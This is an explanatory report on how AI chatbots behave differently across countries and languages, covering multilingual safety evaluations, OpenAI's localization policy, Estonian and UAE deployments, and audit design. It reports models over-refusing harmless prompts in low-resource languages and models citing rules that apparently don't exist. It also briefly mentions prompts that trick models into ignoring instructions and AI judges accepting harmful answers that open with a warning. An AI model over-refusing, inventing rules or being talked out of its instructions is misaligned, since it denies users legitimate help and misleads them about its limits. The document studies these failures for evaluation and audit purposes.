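Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but this doesn't necessarily make their answers more consistent across languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. When models drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers in different languages diverged further.

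This could do the most harm in a war, when each side's media publish their own account of who attacked whom. An Arabic speaker and a Hebrew speaker who asked a chatbot about the same police raid in Jerusalem might get different accounts, and neither would see a refusal or a warning. It is uncertain how large the effect would be during a war, because Waight and colleagues asked about leaders, institutions and political systems, whose reputations change more slowly than war news.

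### Which causes each study can separate

| Possible cause | Oversight Board | Lipphardt and colleagues | Noels and colleagues | Waight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's country | Yes, by changing only the target in each prompt | Partly, because each country had many statements of its own | Partly, because the people differ in more than birthplace | Partly, by comparing language gaps across countries |
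| Prompt's language | No, English only | Yes, with translated statements | Yes, with the same people in several languages | Yes, with the same questions in two languages |
| User's location | No, one address | Partly, because some models were unavailable in some countries | No | No |
| Developer's country | Partly, with two Chinese models out of ten | Partly, with models from several countries | Partly, with models from five countries | No, the commercial models were all American |

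The evidence is strongest for differences by language. Three research groups, each using a different method, gave models the same prompts in more than one language, and all found that the responses differed. No study can fully isolate the effect of the developer's country, because companies also differ in their training data, filters and policies.

### Safety tests in many languages

Governments have begun to test whether models' safety protections hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered violent and nonviolent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its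 instructions.

Protections were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. The choice of model could matter more than the language. In one language, the two models' scores on the same kind of harm differed by as much as 31 points. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

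Human reviewers checked the responses in every language and found that automatic judging can be unreliable. An AI judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, a response began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. The results of other studies that rely on AI judges could contain the same error, and more often in some languages than in others.

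The exercise also showed that an accurately translated prompt can fail as a test when the law differs. One prompt about copyright infringement involved T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, where the poem's copyright has expired, so a model had no reason to refuse. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A test that counted only blunt refusals would make models look more permissive in those languages than they are. This could also explain part of the contrast between German and Zulu, if models decline as firmly in both languages but less directly in Zulu.

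The institutes' next exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two agents in nine languages on tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but only because of one of the two models, and there was no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks for each model and language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Agents could also fail a harmless task by misusing a tool, so the scores measure competence as well as safety.

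Research on less common languages finds larger gaps. In *AfriGuard* (2026), models refused few unsafe prompts in most of the African languages tested, but refused more of the same prompts in English. *IndicSafe* (2026) found the opposite error, with a small Mistral model refusing 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused harmless prompts least often. AI models can therefore be both too permissive and too strict in neglected languages, much like the platforms' classifiers.

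The cause may be different, however. A classifier can't recognize the kingdom's slur for reed cutters as hateful if the word was never in its training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined the internal activity of open models as they read harmful and harmless requests. In low-resource languages, the activity still differed between the two, though less strongly, but the models often failed to refuse the harmful requests. If larger models work the same way, developers might be able to fix many of these failures by strengthening the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, without first collecting huge amounts of text in every language, though this wouldn't teach a model what "old goat" means.

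## How do AI companies set regional differences in model behavior?

Many of the differences researchers have measured across countries and languages were probably unintended. AI companies also create regional differences on purpose, and in February 2026 OpenAI published a policy on how much variation it will allow.

The policy supports OpenAI for Countries, a program in which governments adapt OpenAI's models to local needs. Few countries can build the most advanced models themselves, and OpenAI reports that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us" rather than a translated chatbot. The company therefore has to give governments some influence over its models without letting them control the models' answers.

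### What OpenAI will and won't change

Some principles apply to every use of OpenAI's models. The company won't allow anyone to use them for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Local versions can differ in tone and language, but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented." If a law requires leaving something out, ChatGPT has to indicate in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also has to identify anything added. Platforms rarely needed a rule about additions, because governments mostly asked them to take posts down.

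These further promises don't bind everyone who uses the models, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes clear:

| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions and developers' apps |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Required | Required |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety information | Required | Encouraged |
| Openness about important rules and local changes | Required | Encouraged |
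| Localization doesn't override rules such as objectivity | Required, "except as it relates to legal compliance" | Encouraged |

OpenAI left the exception for legal compliance out of its February announcement, but its promise to mark omissions made for legal reasons implies it. The exception is large because a government that can't persuade OpenAI to respect a custom can pass a law requiring it, and an authoritarian government can do so quickly.

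The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules come first, followed by OpenAI's instructions for a particular product or type of user, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A country rule would fit naturally at the second level, where OpenAI already allows for differences by age and where neither developers nor users could override it.

Developers have a lot of freedom below that level. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, so a company in the imaginary kingdom could probably build an app that always praises the king. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That is reasonable for a shopping app, but it fails if the law imposes the same restriction on every competitor or the developer is the government.

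In March, OpenAI promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Post-training can also slant a model. For ordinary ChatGPT, the rule about substance and balance should cover both system messages and post-training.

Models also don't always follow the written rules. In tests across the whole Model Spec, OpenAI measured 87% compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 72% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced both, and the figures don't show how well either would have handled a local law. Still, a company that promises a notice on every affected response needs near-perfect compliance, so relying on the model alone to write the notice would be risky.

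### A tutor for Estonian schools

Estonia has the most developed pilot. AI Leap, a foundation that runs a national program with the education ministry, worked with OpenAI and the University of Tartu on a learning app for upper secondary schools. The app runs on ChatGPT Edu.

Ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay about Greek gods when a student asks for one, but the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the team continuously tests the app against them. The app keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

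Some changes concern safety. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, found that students treat AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal problems. He explained in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that a student in distress needs Estonia's emergency number, 112, and local youth services, not advice to call 911.

These changes don't fit neatly into OpenAI's division between tone and substance. Asking questions instead of writing the essay changes what the student receives, but not any fact about Greek gods. Replacing 911 with 112 does change a fact, and is obviously right. A better test would be whether the model gives the same answer about the same place wherever the user is. Someone in Texas who asks for Estonia's emergency number should also get 112. The model can use the user's location to work out which country a question is about,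 but the location shouldn't change what the model says about that country.

Even this pilot involves a choice about whose norms count as local. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and a student who thinks more easily in Russian may get less from a tutor that replies only in Estonian. The rule may still be right for a school system that wants to protect a language with about a million speakers.

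Estonia also has the opposite worry, that a foreign company's values will reach its students through the app. AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished it in June 2026 and listed 12 risks. One was "value drift," in which an app controlled by an outside provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another was that an app built entirely in Estonia might be worse and less secure. A small country that wants a good model may therefore have to accept some foreign influence over it. The assessment presents both risks as possible harms, not observed ones.

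The app became available nationally in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used it each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. Roughly that many students were in the pilot year, so the company may have counted everyone who could use the app. By September, the program was expanding to vocational schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

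Early reactions to the app were mixed. About 900 students tried it before the national release, and many liked being asked questions. But 182 later respondents rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report. Students who wanted a finished essay might dislike a tutor that works as intended, so the rating doesn't show that the localization failed. OpenAI warns that satisfaction and usage are not evidence of learning. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomized trial, but the November report did not yet include learning results.

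### A version for the UAE government

The United Arab Emirates is a harder case because its government restricts political speech. On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE.

OpenAI officials confirmed that they were designing a fine-tuned version, meaning one adjusted by further training, for the UAE government to use. The more controversial details came from Albergotti's unnamed sources, who described a version that would accommodate the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI may not have agreed to that.

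Albergotti also reported that people in the UAE would still have the global version of ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt that version where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction applied, which matches its published policy.

If the unnamed sources are right, the government's version might not break OpenAI's rules. The promise about substance and balance covers consumer products, and a government deployment would presumably count as an organization's deployment. The ban on manipulation would still apply, but OpenAI would have to decide whether presenting the monarchy's view violates it. The answer should depend on who uses the chatbot. A press officer who drafts government statements already writes from the government's point of view, so a tool that does the same changes little, but a schoolchild who asks how the country is governed should get an answer that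 includes the views of the government's critics.

Vietnam could threaten to cut Facebook off from its users, but the UAE can also influence OpenAI by offering or withholding capital. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion from investors.

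On November 2, 2026, Altman was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, including a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a Gulf News article that carries the state news agency's account, does not mention a UAE version of ChatGPT or limits on its speech. Neither does *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it is unclear whether officials now use a UAE version.

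Under another of the agreements, OpenAI's models help Abu Dhabi officials check permit applications against regulations, starting with food imports. The government has translated some of its rules into a form that AI systems can read. An official makes the final decision, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. When a chatbot omits something from an answer for legal reasons, it should refer the user to the relevant law at least as clearly.

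The models for this project run on computers inside the UAE. This may keep sensitive data in the country, but it also puts the equipment within the government's reach, just as Facebook's servers in Vietnam were within reach of the government there.

### Where to put a regional rule

Suppose a kingdom requires an AI company to stop its chatbot from joking about the king. The company could put the rule in any of four places, and the choice greatly affects how well it can confine the change to that country, disclose it and undo it.

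| Place | Can the company confine it to one country? | Can users see it? | Can the company reverse it quickly? | Can anyone audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Only by training a separate model | No | No, because it has to train again | With difficulty, by searching the text or comparing answers |
| Post-training | Reliably only in a separate version for that country | Only if the model also learns to disclose it | Only if it kept an earlier version | Mostly by testing many answers |
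| System prompt | Yes, if it knows where the user is | Only if the company publishes the prompt | Yes, by editing the text | Yes, by reading the prompt and testing whether the model follows it |
| Output filter | Yes, if it knows where the user is | Yes, if the filter displays a notice | Yes, by switching it off | Yes, by checking its records and running sample answers through it |

**Training text** is the worst place to apply a legal restriction. The company could delete every joke about the king, but the model might still make one up, and its answers about the king would be less informed in every country. Training text is more useful for teaching a model the kingdom's language and history.

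**Post-training** can produce a more precise refusal, but it is hard to confine that refusal to one country. A platform stores a post separately from the list of countries where it is hidden, so it can block the post only in the kingdom. A model has no such list and uses the same billions of numbers to answer every user. Post-training changes those numbers until the model refuses the jokes it sees in training, and the changed numbers also affect its answers to an exile in Berlin. The Oversight Board's test results may reflect an effect like this, since models in Australia often refused to criticize governments that punish criticism at home.

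The company could instead train the model to refuse only when the system prompt places the user in the kingdom. It would show the model the same request with and without that information, and reward it for refusing with the information and joking without it. This resembles the training of CoPE, the classifier that learned to apply whichever policy it received. But a model can learn a broader rule than intended, such as that jokes about monarchs are risky. It might then refuse to joke about the king of another country, and the company would find out only if it tested for that.

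A separate version for the kingdom avoids the problem. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts an existing model for each country through post-training, because training a new one each time would cost too much. The company would still have to adapt and test each country's version again whenever it updated the main model, so a kingdom with few users could easily end up with an old version.

**A system prompt** is much easier to confine to one region and to change. The company can delete a line about the king the day the law changes. However, users may not know the line is there, and those who do can sometimes talk the model out of following it. Models also respond to such instructions somewhat unpredictably.

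**An output filter** checks the answer after the model has written it. The filter can log each block, so it can also display an accurate notice. A model that learned a refusal in training can't do this reliably, because it has no record of where the refusal came from. Some models in the Oversight Board's test cited rules that apparently didn't exist. But a filter may misclassify answers in the kingdom's language, blocking praise of an old goat on a farm and missing an actual joke about the king.

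A company should therefore use post-training for regional behaviors that do little harm if they also affect users elsewhere, such as fluency in a dialect. It should put legal restrictions in a published system prompt or an output filter, where it can limit them to the region and remove them easily. The drawback is that such restrictions are also quick to add, so the company can no longer tell a ministry that the change is technically difficult.

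Companies that release their models for download have fewer ways to vary behavior by region. Anyone can run a downloaded copy without the company's system prompt and filters, so the company can count only on what the model learned in training. As Albergotti points out, people can use such copies to escape local censorship, but the copies can also spread it. If a Chinese developer trains a model to meet its government's "Core Socialist Values" requirement, everyone who downloads the model gets the resulting behavior, and the developer can't remove it from copies that people already have.

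### How an answer differs from a post

An AI company that restricts an answer also decides what the user will read instead, whereas a platform that hides a post only restricts what someone else wrote. The woman who asks for a joke about the king could get a refusal, a history of the dynasty or a poem in praise of the forty bridges. A government can therefore demand particular words as well as restrictions, as in the reported hopes that the UAE's chatbot would "project a political line." Platforms' procedures for government requests deal mostly with whether a restriction is lawful and narrow enough, so they don't help much with a demand to write propaganda.

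AI companies also have a harder time than social media companies blaming users for content, because their own models write it. Facebook could say that it hadn't written the posts in Myanmar, even if its software promoted them. An AI company can't blame another user for what its chatbot says about a country's king, though it can point to instructions from a developer or the person asking.

Conversations with a chatbot are also private. When Facebook hid Nguyen Van Dai's posts in Vietnam, he could still read them in Germany and knew what his followers were missing. When a chatbot restricts an answer, there is usually no one in his position. A user sees only the answer she received and may never compare it with the one a friend abroad got to the same question.

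More surveillance would be a bad solution. Estonia now treats a student's chats with the app as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's explicit consent, even if the student writes something worrying. In a country that punishes dissent or homosexuality, access to a person's questions could be more dangerous than a bad answer. Companies can study regional behavior with their own test questions, without reading most users' conversations.

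Platforms can find some of their worst mistakes by watching what people share. When a false rumor reaches a million people, sharing surges visibly, and Meta can limit resharing before anyone has decided whether the rumor is true. A chatbot's answers don't spread from user to user in this way, so a single harmful answer may do less damage. But the model can give the same false answer to a million people in separate conversations without producing any surge, so the company has to look for the error by topic and language.

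TikTok's reviewers mixed up regional rules, but AI companies have a clear advantage because human memory doesn't limit how many rulebooks they can have. This would help a company that wanted a detailed list of affectionate insults for every language. It would also help governments impose speech restrictions, since a company could maintain separate ones for 190 countries with little extra staff. Abu Dhabi's project puts rules for food imports and other routine permits into machine-readable form, and a government could do the same with its speech laws.

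### A question about gay rights

Suppose the kingdom bans favorable speech about homosexuality. A 19-year-old there asks a chatbot whether being gay is an illness and why some countries allow same-sex couples to marry.

Without local restrictions, a good answer would explain that the World Health Organization stopped classifying homosexuality as a disease in 1990. It would set out the main arguments for and against same-sex marriage, and it would warn him about the kingdom's law. Each design could give him something different:

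| Design | What he might read |
|---|---|
| Local tone only | The same facts and arguments in more formal language, with an acknowledgment that many people in the kingdom disapprove |
| Training text mostly from the kingdom's media | A confident statement that homosexuality is a foreign habit, with no sign that anything is missing |
| Refusals taught in post-training | A polite refusal, or a few vague sentences about respecting different cultures |
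| System prompt that describes the law and requires a notice | The law, the objections to same-sex marriage, and a notice that the arguments in favor are missing for legal reasons |
| Output filter | A fixed notice in place of the whole answer, even the parts that were legal |

Only the first design fully respects OpenAI's line between tone and substance, and it probably breaks the kingdom's law. The system prompt follows OpenAI's procedure because it marks the omission and gives the reason. But including only the objections changes the balance of the answer, and the notice doesn't restore the missing arguments. A company can keep to OpenAI's line despite local custom, but not while obeying a law like this one.

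The company could limit the damage by leaving out the objections too. The young man would learn less, but the company wouldn't be giving him a one-sided case, and he can hear the objections anywhere in the kingdom. It should still tell him the medical fact that he isn't ill, even though a cautious lawyer might call that favorable speech, because a teenager whose family wants to have him "cured" needs to know it. OpenAI promises consumers easy access to safety-critical information, and this fact should count as that.

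The wording of the notice also matters. Albergotti imagines a message telling users that their request violates the law in their country. That could frighten someone who has only asked a question, and it may be wrong, because a ban on favorable speech doesn't necessarily make it a crime to ask. It would be more accurate to say that the company has left out certain arguments because the law restricts them. This would also put the responsibility on the company and the government.

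Even a change of tone can affect the substance. The kingdom's language may have an old word for gay people that is an insult and a newer one that many readers consider foreign, and the model has to choose one. It could also open with a warning that the subject is sensitive, or put the objections first and describe them more warmly. These choices could change a reader's view of gay people even if the answer includes all the same facts. A company that wants to limit localization to tone should have people from the kingdom, including gay people, read both versions and say what each one implies.

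The young man's protection also depends on which version of the chatbot he uses. OpenAI promises him a notice in ordinary ChatGPT but only encourages one in a version that his university or a ministry provides. OpenAI says people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That helps him only if those products are available in the kingdom and he has reason to suspect that the first answer was incomplete.

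## How can regional differences be audited?

An auditor can measure how a chatbot's answers differ between countries, but a company doesn't have to fix everything the auditor finds, as outside checks on social media platforms have shown.

### What a review changed at Meta

BSR, the consultancy that found Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew unequally in May 2021, made 21 recommendations. In its first response, Meta (2022) accepted ten, accepted four in part, promised to assess whether six were feasible and declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media companies.

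In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. This is Meta's own tally, and its definitions are generous. Meta calls a recommendation "complete" if it has fully or partly carried out its own commitment, which was sometimes narrower than what BSR asked for. For example, Meta agreed only in part to add staff to the channels that trusted partners use, and the update gives no staff numbers. Meta also says it was already doing four of the 16 before the review, and it had previously counted those four under "no further action." At most 12 of the 21 recommendations therefore led to something new.

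Even an accepted recommendation could lead to little change. Meta accepted the recommendation to track over- and under-enforcement during a crisis, then described the monitoring it already did.

Meta did make some real changes. It launched a Hebrew classifier and stopped contractors' employees from adding words to its blocklists without approval from its own experts. The approval requirement directly addresses the mistake that hid #AlAqsa.

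Meta was less willing to produce information that outsiders could use to check its work. It dropped the recommendation to track how much hate speech targets each group, such as Jews or Muslims. It also dropped a plan to tell users more precisely why a post led to a strike. The recommendation still in progress concerned government requests. In 2021, Meta promised five numbers for each country: how many requests it received, how many posts they covered, and how many of those posts it removed under its own rules, blocked under local law, or left alone. It has still not published the full set for countries like Vietnam.

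### Who can make a company change?

A commissioned review like BSR's is one of four main outside checks on platforms, and they differ greatly in their powers.

| Check | Who chooses the question? | What can the checkers see? | Who can compel change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review | The company, sometimes under outside pressure | Internal data that the company shares | Nobody outside the company |
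| Oversight Board | The Board, through the cases it selects | Information about the case, including Meta's answers | The Board, but only on individual posts |
| Audit under the EU's Digital Services Act | The law, which lists the duties to check | Internal data and premises, which the company must open to auditors | The European Commission, with fines |
| Outside research | The researchers | Mostly public data | Nobody |

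Meta had BSR carry out a rapid review instead of a full human rights impact assessment so that Meta could act on the results sooner. That may have been sensible, but it let the company under review decide how thorough the review would be.

The Oversight Board is more independent, since Meta funds it through a trust that the company can't revoke or control. If the Board decides a post should go back up on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, Meta has to restore it. Meta must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations but can refuse to follow them. The Board has no authority over other AI companies.

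The Digital Services Act is the strongest of the four. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to be audited every year. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, which is a weakness, but after a critical audit the company must adopt the recommended measures within a month or justify not doing so. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The law also lets approved researchers request internal data, but only to study risks within the EU, so it wouldn't help someone investigating Kiswahili posts in Tanzania. The audit rules apply to a chatbot only if the Commission classifies the service as a very large platform or search engine.

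AI models are easier for outside researchers to test than social media platforms are, because the researchers don't need the company's data. The tests can also be cheap. Lipphardt and colleagues collected and automatically scored over 700,000 replies for €5,104, or less than a cent each, not counting the price of their own computers. But outsiders can't see a company's training data, private system prompts or filter records, so they can measure a difference much more easily than they can explain it.

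### Designing an audit for the kingdom

To test whether a chatbot treats the king of the imaginary kingdom differently from other rulers, an auditor can start with requests that differ only in their target, such as asking for a limerick about this king, then about another country's king, and then about the president of the neighboring republic. The second king is important because a model that jokes about the president but not about this king might avoid jokes about all royalty. The Oversight Board could make a similar comparison because it included monarchies both with and without enforced laws against insulting the monarch.

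Some of the requests should come from people who know the kingdom, because a list translated from English won't include any about the forty bridges. When Lipphardt and colleagues asked native speakers to check their translations, the speakers added an average of ten new statements about their own countries.

Next, the auditor should vary the language and the location separately. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

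| Refusals of jokes about the king | Sent from the kingdom | Sent from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| In the kingdom's language | 42% | 17% |
| In English | 40% | 15% |

Moving the user into the kingdom raises refusals by 25 percentage points, while changing the language raises them by only two, so the cause is probably a filter or a system prompt that depends on the user's country. Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells would have shown a 27-point gap that either language or location could explain. The auditor also has to confirm where the requests appear to come from. Lipphardt and colleagues checked their VPN addresses against a separate database because VPN services sometimes misreport their locations.

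The auditor should test both the chatbot people use and its underlying model. If the chatbot refuses a request that the underlying model fulfills, the restriction is probably in the chatbot's system prompt or filters. The Board tested only the underlying models, and it used a system prompt to tell them to follow the user's instructions exactly. This made the models easier to compare but may also have made them more compliant than a consumer chatbot.

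Half of the requests should be ones that the model ought to refuse, such as a request for a post that uses the slur for reed cutters to insult a family. Otherwise the audit can detect over-enforcement but not under-enforcement. Suppose the auditor sends 100 requests of each kind in two languages, with these invented results:

| | English | The kingdom's language |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed requests refused | 5 | 40 |
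| Forbidden requests refused | 95 | 60 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |

The overall refusal rate is the same, but in the kingdom's language the model refuses eight times as many harmless requests and fulfills eight times as many harmful ones.

Evasive answers need a separate category but are hard to define. Two people checked more than 12,000 decisions by the classifier that Lipphardt and colleagues built and found it right 91% of the time, but they were applying the study's own broad definition. The Board used a more concrete test for each type of request. For example, it counted a limerick as a refusal if the poem mentioned no negative trait or action of its target. Its reviewers then agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.964 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. Most of its cases were easier, since refusals tend to be short and explicit, but specific questions still seem the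 better approach. For the king, raters could answer "Does the reply contain a joke?" and "Is the king its target?" If the reply were a polite history of the dynasty, the answer to the first question would be no.

The auditor also has to repeat the test after every model update. The Board warns that models change often, and it published its results four months after running its test. It is best to compare two versions on the same day, with the same requests, while both are still available. Publishing the requests, as Lipphardt and colleagues did, lets other people check the audit, but a company could then train its model to do well on those requests. The auditor should keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

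### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a model refuses 14% of critical requests about other rulers, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 24% for the king. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of requests needed in each group is then roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.24 − 0.14)² ≈ 240

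The first bracket comes from the two error rates the auditor will accept. The second measures how much the refusals in each group vary by chance, and the last is the size of the gap. Because the formula squares the gap, small differences are expensive to detect:

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 14% and 34% | About 70 |
| 14% and 24% | About 240 |
| 14% and 19% | About 860 |

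These have to be independent requests. Sending one request five times produces five replies but much less than five requests' worth of information, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. If the correlation between replies to the same request is 0.8, where 1 would mean that they always match, the five replies count as:

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 requests

For each group of countries, the Board sent each model 40 different requests for critical flyers and limericks, sending each request five times. If replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.8, those 200 replies provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If a model refused 14% of requests about the permissive countries, a test of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. The Board's averages across ten models are more reliable than its figures for any single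 model.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. Claude Sonnet 4 was completely consistent about Donald Trump and the Saudi crown prince, but it refused to write two of five flyers against Japan's prime minister. If the correlation were 0.3, five replies would count as 2.3 requests. An auditor can estimate the correlation in a small trial before deciding how many requests to write.

Auditors should usually spend money on new requests rather than repeats. If replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.8, an auditor learns as much from sending 240 different requests once each as from collecting about 1,000 replies to roughly 200 requests. A few repeats are still useful because they show whether a user who gets a refusal could get the joke by asking again.

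An audit that covers few countries can't make up for it by testing more requests about each one. The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones, but the plausible range ran from 2.75 to 27.1, partly because it compared only five jurisdictions with five others. Testing another thousand requests about Thailand wouldn't show how often requests about Vietnam are refused.

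An auditor who compares many countries will also find some differences by chance. If each of 20 comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is likely even if the model treats all 20 countries alike. Before accusing a company, the auditor should use new requests to retest the countries where it found differences.

### Who should judge the replies?

Sending the requests costs little, but rating the replies takes many hours. Suppose the auditor sends 240 allowed and 240 forbidden requests, each in two languages and from two locations, which makes 1,920 replies. At the average cost that Lipphardt and colleagues paid, these would cost about €14. If six people each spend two minutes on every reply, they will need 384 hours in total. Auditors may therefore be tempted to use few raters or to have software rate the replies.

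*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) shows why the choice of raters matters. The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). Each person rated 40 comments from a set of over 4,500, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

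The average score was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the differences but did not remove them. However, an unusual group of raters can distort a country's result. China had the lowest average of any country, and more than two-thirds of its raters were between 30 and 50, a larger share than anywhere else.

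Differences between individual raters explained 39.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. By a rough calculation, an auditor would have to average the scores of about 14 people from each country before chance differences between panels became as small as the typical difference between countries. With three raters from the kingdom and three from the republic, the two panels could easily disagree just because one rater is strict. Having every rater judge replies about both countries would help, because a strict rater would then lower both scores.

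A larger panel also needs raters from different groups. If nine of ten raters come from the kingdom's majority and the tenth is a reed cutter, a majority vote could label the slur an ordinary word for people who cut reeds. The auditor should recruit enough reed cutters to report that group's judgments separately, and do the same for supporters and critics of the king. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fair treatment of marginalized people within it.

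Software has the same problem, because it also learns from particular people's judgments. When the researchers compared their raters with Google's Perspective tool, the tool's scores agreed most with raters in Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those in Oceania and the region that includes China.

All the comments in the study were in English, and all the participants reported reading and writing it well, so the results don't show how Egyptians would judge insults in Arabic. Judging offensiveness is more subjective than deciding whether a reply contains a joke, so an auditor could use a small panel for the factual questions and save the large, varied one for questions of harm.

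Raters could also face serious risk if they spend a week reading jokes about the king in a country that punishes insults to him. Lipphardt and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and told their native speakers in advance that the statements were sensitive. Recruiting people abroad is safer, but emigrants may be more critical of the king than those who stayed, or may not know the newest slang. An auditor could ask people in the country about harmless idioms and have people abroad judge the political replies.

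### What the Oversight Board wants from AI companies

An audit can reveal that a chatbot refuses jokes about the king, but not whether a ministry asked for this. The Board therefore recommends that AI companies:

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to use by the public
- publish a policy for government demands that conflict with international human rights law
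- tell users when a law, company policy, government request or informal pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, naming the country and the restriction
- carry out human rights due diligence at every stage, including a search for restrictions that a model has learned by accident
- give businesses and governments that build on a model standard documents about its risks and safeguards

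In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor also calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Suzor is a member of the Board and helped carry out its study.

The notices could help people sooner than the other measures, but a company can write one only for a restriction it knows about. If a model learned its caution from the kingdom's newspapers, the company may not realize it needs a notice. Finding such cases takes due diligence and outside audits.

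The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for their responses to the Board's study, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), but its story on the day the study was published quoted none of them. A lack of response on the first day is weak evidence of what a company will do, and OpenAI had already promised in February to notify consumers of omissions made for legal reasons. But the Board also wants users to know about informal pressure, which a company may find much more awkward to admit.

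The Board also tried to get the information from governments by sending freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). It asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' replies, asked companies to include or exclude specific information, or asked for models to promote or avoid certain opinions.

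Not one agency provided the information:

- All the agencies in Brazil and Germany, three of the four in India, and Britain's Home Office and media regulator said they had no such information or no relevant policy.
- India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidentiality, and refused again on appeal.
- London's Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy, but would neither confirm nor deny holding the other information.
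- Britain's technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, then did not reply to a narrower version.
- South Africa's communications department gave no formal response.

Asare-Kyei, who is also a Board member, treats these replies as evidence of secrecy. Some are, but an agency that has never contacted an AI company would also reply that it has no information. The Board chose countries with workable freedom of information laws, so its results can't be used to judge official pressure in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, where such pressure is probably a bigger concern.

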